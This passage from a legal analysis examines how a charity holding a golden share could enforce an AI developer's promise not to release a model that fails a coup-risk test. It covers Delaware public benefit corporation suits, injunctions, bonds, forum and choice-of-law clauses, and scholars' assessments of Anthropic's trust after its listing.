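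The enforcers of a purpose trust can sue its trustees, but not the company. They could stop trustees from wrongly giving consent, but could do nothing if Larch ignored the trustees' refusal. If the company disputes who is on the board, section 225 of Delaware's company statute lets trustees who elect directors ask the Court of Chancery to decide, and the court usually hears these cases quickly.

Someone who never signed a contract can enforce it if the parties intended to give them that right. American judges want clear evidence of that intent, and "the public" is usually too broad a group to qualify. For example, Larch and the institute could name an association of election officials and state that it may sue. The wording matters, as it did when a judge dismissed the Ben & Jerry's Foundation's claims. In England, a 1999 statute lets a named outsider enforce a term if the contract expressly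 permits it.

Larch's employees have no right to enforce the refusal unless a contract gives them one. They would be more useful as informants. California's SB 53 protects some safety staff from retaliation if they report a catastrophic danger, but a coup may not count as one. Larch's employment contracts should therefore allow any employee to tell the institute about a suspected breach.

Members of the public ordinarily cannot sue. In federal court they would also have to show a concrete injury of their own, which is hard to do before a coup.

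### Suing a public benefit corporation over its purpose

If Larch were a public benefit corporation, stockholders could also argue that its directors had failed to balance profit against the public benefit. Section 367 in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* restricts such suits to plaintiffs who together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares. If the company is listed, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%. The Delaware Code's *§ 367 Derivative suits* (2019) applied the threshold only to derivative suits, but since 2020 it has applied to all suits over the balancing.

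A stock market listing makes the threshold much easier to meet. Anthropic is worth more than $1 trillion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), so 2% of it would cost over $20 billion, whereas $2 million of stock is enough once the company is listed. Anthropic's 5,300 employees together hold an estimated $232 billion in equity, according to NPR, or about $44 million each on average, so many of them could probably sue alone. But winning would lower the value of their own shares. A charity could be a better plaintiff. Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, and a charity that received and kept $2 million of that stock would meet the threshold.

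Anthropic's trustees could not meet the threshold for challenging the balancing, because their single share has no economic rights. The institute's golden share would also count for little toward the threshold, but the institute doesn't need to meet it to enforce the share's own terms. If the institute wanted to challenge the balancing as well, it could buy a little over $2 million of Larch's listed stock. It should buy early, because a derivative plaintiff must have owned stock when the wrong took place.

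Winning would be harder than qualifying to sue. Under section 365, the company's purpose does not give directors a duty to the public. They satisfy their duty to stockholders if their decision is informed, free of conflicts and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." A board that commissioned a report on lost sales, discussed it and voted to drop the refusal would probably meet that standard. Unless the directors had a conflict of interest, a plaintiff would have to ask for an injunction instead of damages, according to Practical Law (2020). An injunction would still suit an institute that cares more about restoring the refusal than about money.

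Few people have tried to sue over the duties of directors at public benefit corporations. Delaware had allowed these corporations for 13 years before a judge there published a decision on those duties, in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, in July 2026. The law firm Weil counts nearly two dozen Delaware public benefit corporations that are listed on a stock exchange or soon will be.

The case concerned MPower Financing, a student loan company that was running short of cash in early 2025. A committee of independent directors looked for other offers, then accepted money from two existing lenders on terms that could raise the lenders' stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Some stockholders sued, arguing that directors who sell control must get the best price reasonably available. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that this rule does not apply to a public benefit corporation, whose directors must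 also weigh interests besides the stockholders'. Morrison Foerster (2026) reports that he dismissed the complaint with prejudice, so the stockholders cannot file it again.

These plaintiffs wanted a better price, not more attention to the mission. Greco and Guarnera (2026) explain in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* that the plaintiffs conceded that the committee was independent and challenged only its search for other offers. Cook left open whether judges should examine the balancing more closely when control changes hands. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026) conclude in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that careful boards now have "significant protection and flexibility." Their firm advises Anthropic, and Simmerman helped design the company's trust, but Greco and Guarnera, who work elsewhere,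 read the ruling the same way.

Under that ruling, Larch's directors could turn down a $24 billion bid and take $20 billion from a buyer who would keep the refusal, but they could also take the $24 billion. No stockholder appears to have won an order in Delaware forcing a public benefit corporation to follow its purpose.

### Before and after a release

Suppose Larch gives the institute ten business days' notice that it will deploy a failed model. The institute can ask the Delaware Court of Chancery for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can grant within days to keep things as they are. The institute would then seek a preliminary injunction to last until trial. To get one, it must show that it will probably win, that it would otherwise suffer harm that money can't repair, and that blocking the deployment would do less damage than allowing it.

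The court's judges specialize in company law, sit without juries and can move fast. When Twitter sued Elon Musk on July 12, 2022, the court set the trial for October 17. A dispute over whether Larch has a certificate from the Tester should be simpler than Twitter's case. But the court mainly hears requests for court orders, so a claim only for the promised payment would ordinarily go to another Delaware court.

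The institute may find it harder to post a bond than to provide the evidence. A plaintiff who wants an injunction before trial must normally post a bond to cover the defendant's losses if the judge later decides the injunction was a mistake. If the blocked model would earn Larch $10 million a day and the trial is 90 days away, Larch could ask for a bond of $900 million, which is 12 times the institute's $75 million endowment. In Delaware, a wrongly blocked defendant can recover only up to the amount of the bond, so a small bond would limit the institute's liability. The founders should agree on the amount in advance, although the judge need not accept it.

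A court's options after a release depend on where the model is. If Larch runs the model on its own servers, a judge can order Larch to switch it off. Users will keep any plans the model has already written for them but won't get new ones. If Larch has sold a copy of the weights, the judge may be able to order the buyer to stop using it, provided the buyer is within the court's jurisdiction and knew of the breach. If anyone has published the weights, the judge can't get them back, but can still fine Larch for disobeying an earlier order or make it pay damages, which might deter other developers.

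The institute's contract should therefore make Larch wait while a judge considers the case:

> If the Holder asks a court to stop a breach, Larch will not use or transfer the disputed model for 30 days or until the court rules on the request, whichever comes first. Larch accepts that money cannot repair the harm and that security of $1 million is enough. The Holder may sue in any court with power over Larch. Larch may sue the Holder only in the Delaware Court of Chancery.

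A board could ignore this clause too, but it would be breaking a clear promise about dates, which a judge can enforce without deciding whether the Coup Test was fair. An institute that abused the clause could delay a good model by a month, at a cost of $300 million, so the founders might let the institute use it only once per model.

### How the courts compare

| Forum | Before the release | Afterwards | Main drawback |
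|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware Court of Chancery | Can block it within days and hold a trial within months | Can declare the board's act void and order Larch to switch the model off | Limited reach over people and companies abroad |
| Federal court | Can block it within days | Can order a shutdown and, if copyright applies, the seizure of copies | May refuse to hear a holder that has lost nothing |
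| Private arbitration | An emergency arbitrator can forbid it, often within two weeks | Can award money in a form that courts in most countries will enforce | Binds only those who agreed to arbitrate |
| English court | Can block it within days | Can order a shutdown, and is more likely to uphold a large agreed payment | American courts may not enforce its injunctions |
| Offshore trust court | Can order trustees to refuse consent | Can replace the trustees | Little or no power over Larch |

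Federal courts hear only certain kinds of case, so if Larch and the institute are both Delaware corporations, an ordinary contract dispute between them will usually belong in a state court. A copyright claim over the weights would have to go to a federal court, but the owner normally can't sue until the Copyright Office has registered the copyright or refused to register it. The institute should apply for registration as soon as Larch transfers each model.

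Even then, federal judges may ask what the institute has lost. In *Dinerstein v. Google* (2023), a case about a hospital that had shared patient records with Google, a federal appeals court held that a broken contract alone does not give someone standing to seek damages. Other appeals courts have been more willing to find standing. Delaware's courts are not bound by the federal rule, which is a good reason for the institute to prefer them.

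A listed company's stockholders can also sue in federal court if the company misled them and they lost money. On the day Anthropic listed, Dario Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. If Anthropic had secretly planned otherwise, investors might have a claim, though judges often dismiss suits over statements this broad. Any damages would go to the investors and wouldn't restore the safeguard.

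Arbitration is more useful if Larch might move the work abroad. More than 170 countries have joined the New York Convention, a 1958 treaty under which their courts enforce foreign arbitration awards, so the institute could pursue a subsidiary overseas if the subsidiary had signed the agreement. But an emergency arbitrator under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce has 15 days to decide after receiving the file, by which time Larch's ten business days of notice would have run out. The Stockholm Chamber of Commerce allows five days. Arbitrators also cannot punish disobedience, so the institute would still need a judge if Larch ignored the order. Confidential hearings would protect details of Larch's models, but they could also hide a settlement in which the institute gave way. The contract should require both sides to publish the result.

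English judges can act as quickly as Delaware's, but they usually require anyone seeking an injunction to promise to pay for any loss it wrongly causes, without the cap that a Delaware bond provides. The loser also normally pays much of the winner's legal costs. Either rule could deter a charity with $75 million from suing.

An offshore court would help mainly if a purpose trust held the golden share. One advantage of Bermuda is that its attorney general can ask the court to enforce a purpose trust if nobody else is able and willing to. But Delaware treats shares in its companies as located in Delaware, whoever holds them, so a Delaware judge could still decide what the golden share allows.

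### Choosing the court and the law

A contract can name the court that will hear disputes and, separately, the law it will apply. Without a forum clause, Larch's board could sue first, in whichever court seemed most likely to agree, and ask for a ruling that the veto was invalid. A choice-of-law clause usually works if the parties or the deal have a real connection with the chosen place and its law doesn't conflict with a basic policy of a state with a stronger interest. Delaware requires less, because a statute lets parties to a contract worth at least $100,000 choose its law and accept the jurisdiction of its courts.

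The parties can't choose the law on every question. Under the internal affairs doctrine, courts apply the law of the state where a company is incorporated to the relations among the company, its directors and its stockholders. The Delaware Supreme Court did so in *VantagePoint v. Examen* (2005). Examen was incorporated in Delaware but did most of its business in California. VantagePoint owned 83% of Examen's preferred stock and wanted to block a merger. California law would have given the preferred stock a separate vote, but Delaware law did not, so the merger went ahead.

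Larch and the institute could therefore choose English law for the promise to pay, but Delaware law would still govern whether the golden share had a class vote and whether the board had the power to grant the veto. The founders should put the two promises in separate contracts, so that a Delaware judge hearing an urgent case doesn't need expert evidence on English law. They also can't use the charter to send every dispute to arbitration, because Section 115 of the company statute lets a charter require stockholders to bring internal disputes in Delaware's courts but doesn't let it bar them from doing so. The parties have more freedom in a contract that the stockholder signs, as the *Masimo* ruling showed.

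### What scholars said when Anthropic listed

Law professors disagreed about how much of Anthropic's structure would hold against commercial pressure. Gadinis (2026) argues more favorably that the public benefit form and the trust together would let directors accept a falling share price for the sake of safety. Gadinis also told Ortutay that a listed company's desire to earn investors' confidence through disclosure could be as powerful as its formal controls.

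But Gadinis thinks Anthropic is weak on monitoring, which matters because even a plaintiff with standing can't sue over a change that nobody has reported. In scandals from Enron to FTX, insiders knew of the trouble long before outsiders did, and Anthropic admits that its monitoring does not cover every use of its models.

The trustees also have limited power over the board. Ortutay reports that they elect three of the seven directors. They nominate a fourth, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of a board committee that the founders are expected to control. Gadinis concluded that the trustees "may not be able to remove a majority" if they disagreed with the directors. Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had found no explicit rule in the prospectus on who has the final say over releasing a dangerous model. Without such a rule, a plaintiff would struggle to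 show that the wrong person had approved a release.

Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School was more worried about the founders and employees, who could "basically ally against the trustee" in a dispute over delaying a model. According to NPR, dissolving the trust requires the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote of stockholders with voting rights. Any one founder could therefore block the dissolution. But if all seven agreed and the vote passed, the dissolution would follow the rules, and a plaintiff who wanted to keep the trust would have no breach to sue over.

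Jesse Fried expected a listing to put pressure on OpenAI's terms too. He told Fortune (2026) in June that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify their 2025 agreement if the company's structure made it hard to get a good valuation.

Some of this disagreement is about what the public benefit form is for. Joo (2026), in *Can Entity Law Cure Corporate Social Irresponsibility?*, discusses the law professor Michael Dorff's view that public benefit statutes are "good reinforcement tools but not good enforcement tools." Joo agrees but is less optimistic. Reinforcement may be enough while a company's leaders still believe in the mission, as Anthropic's founders say they do. Larch's founders are planning for a board that does not believe in it, so they would have to write the right to sue into the golden share and the contract.
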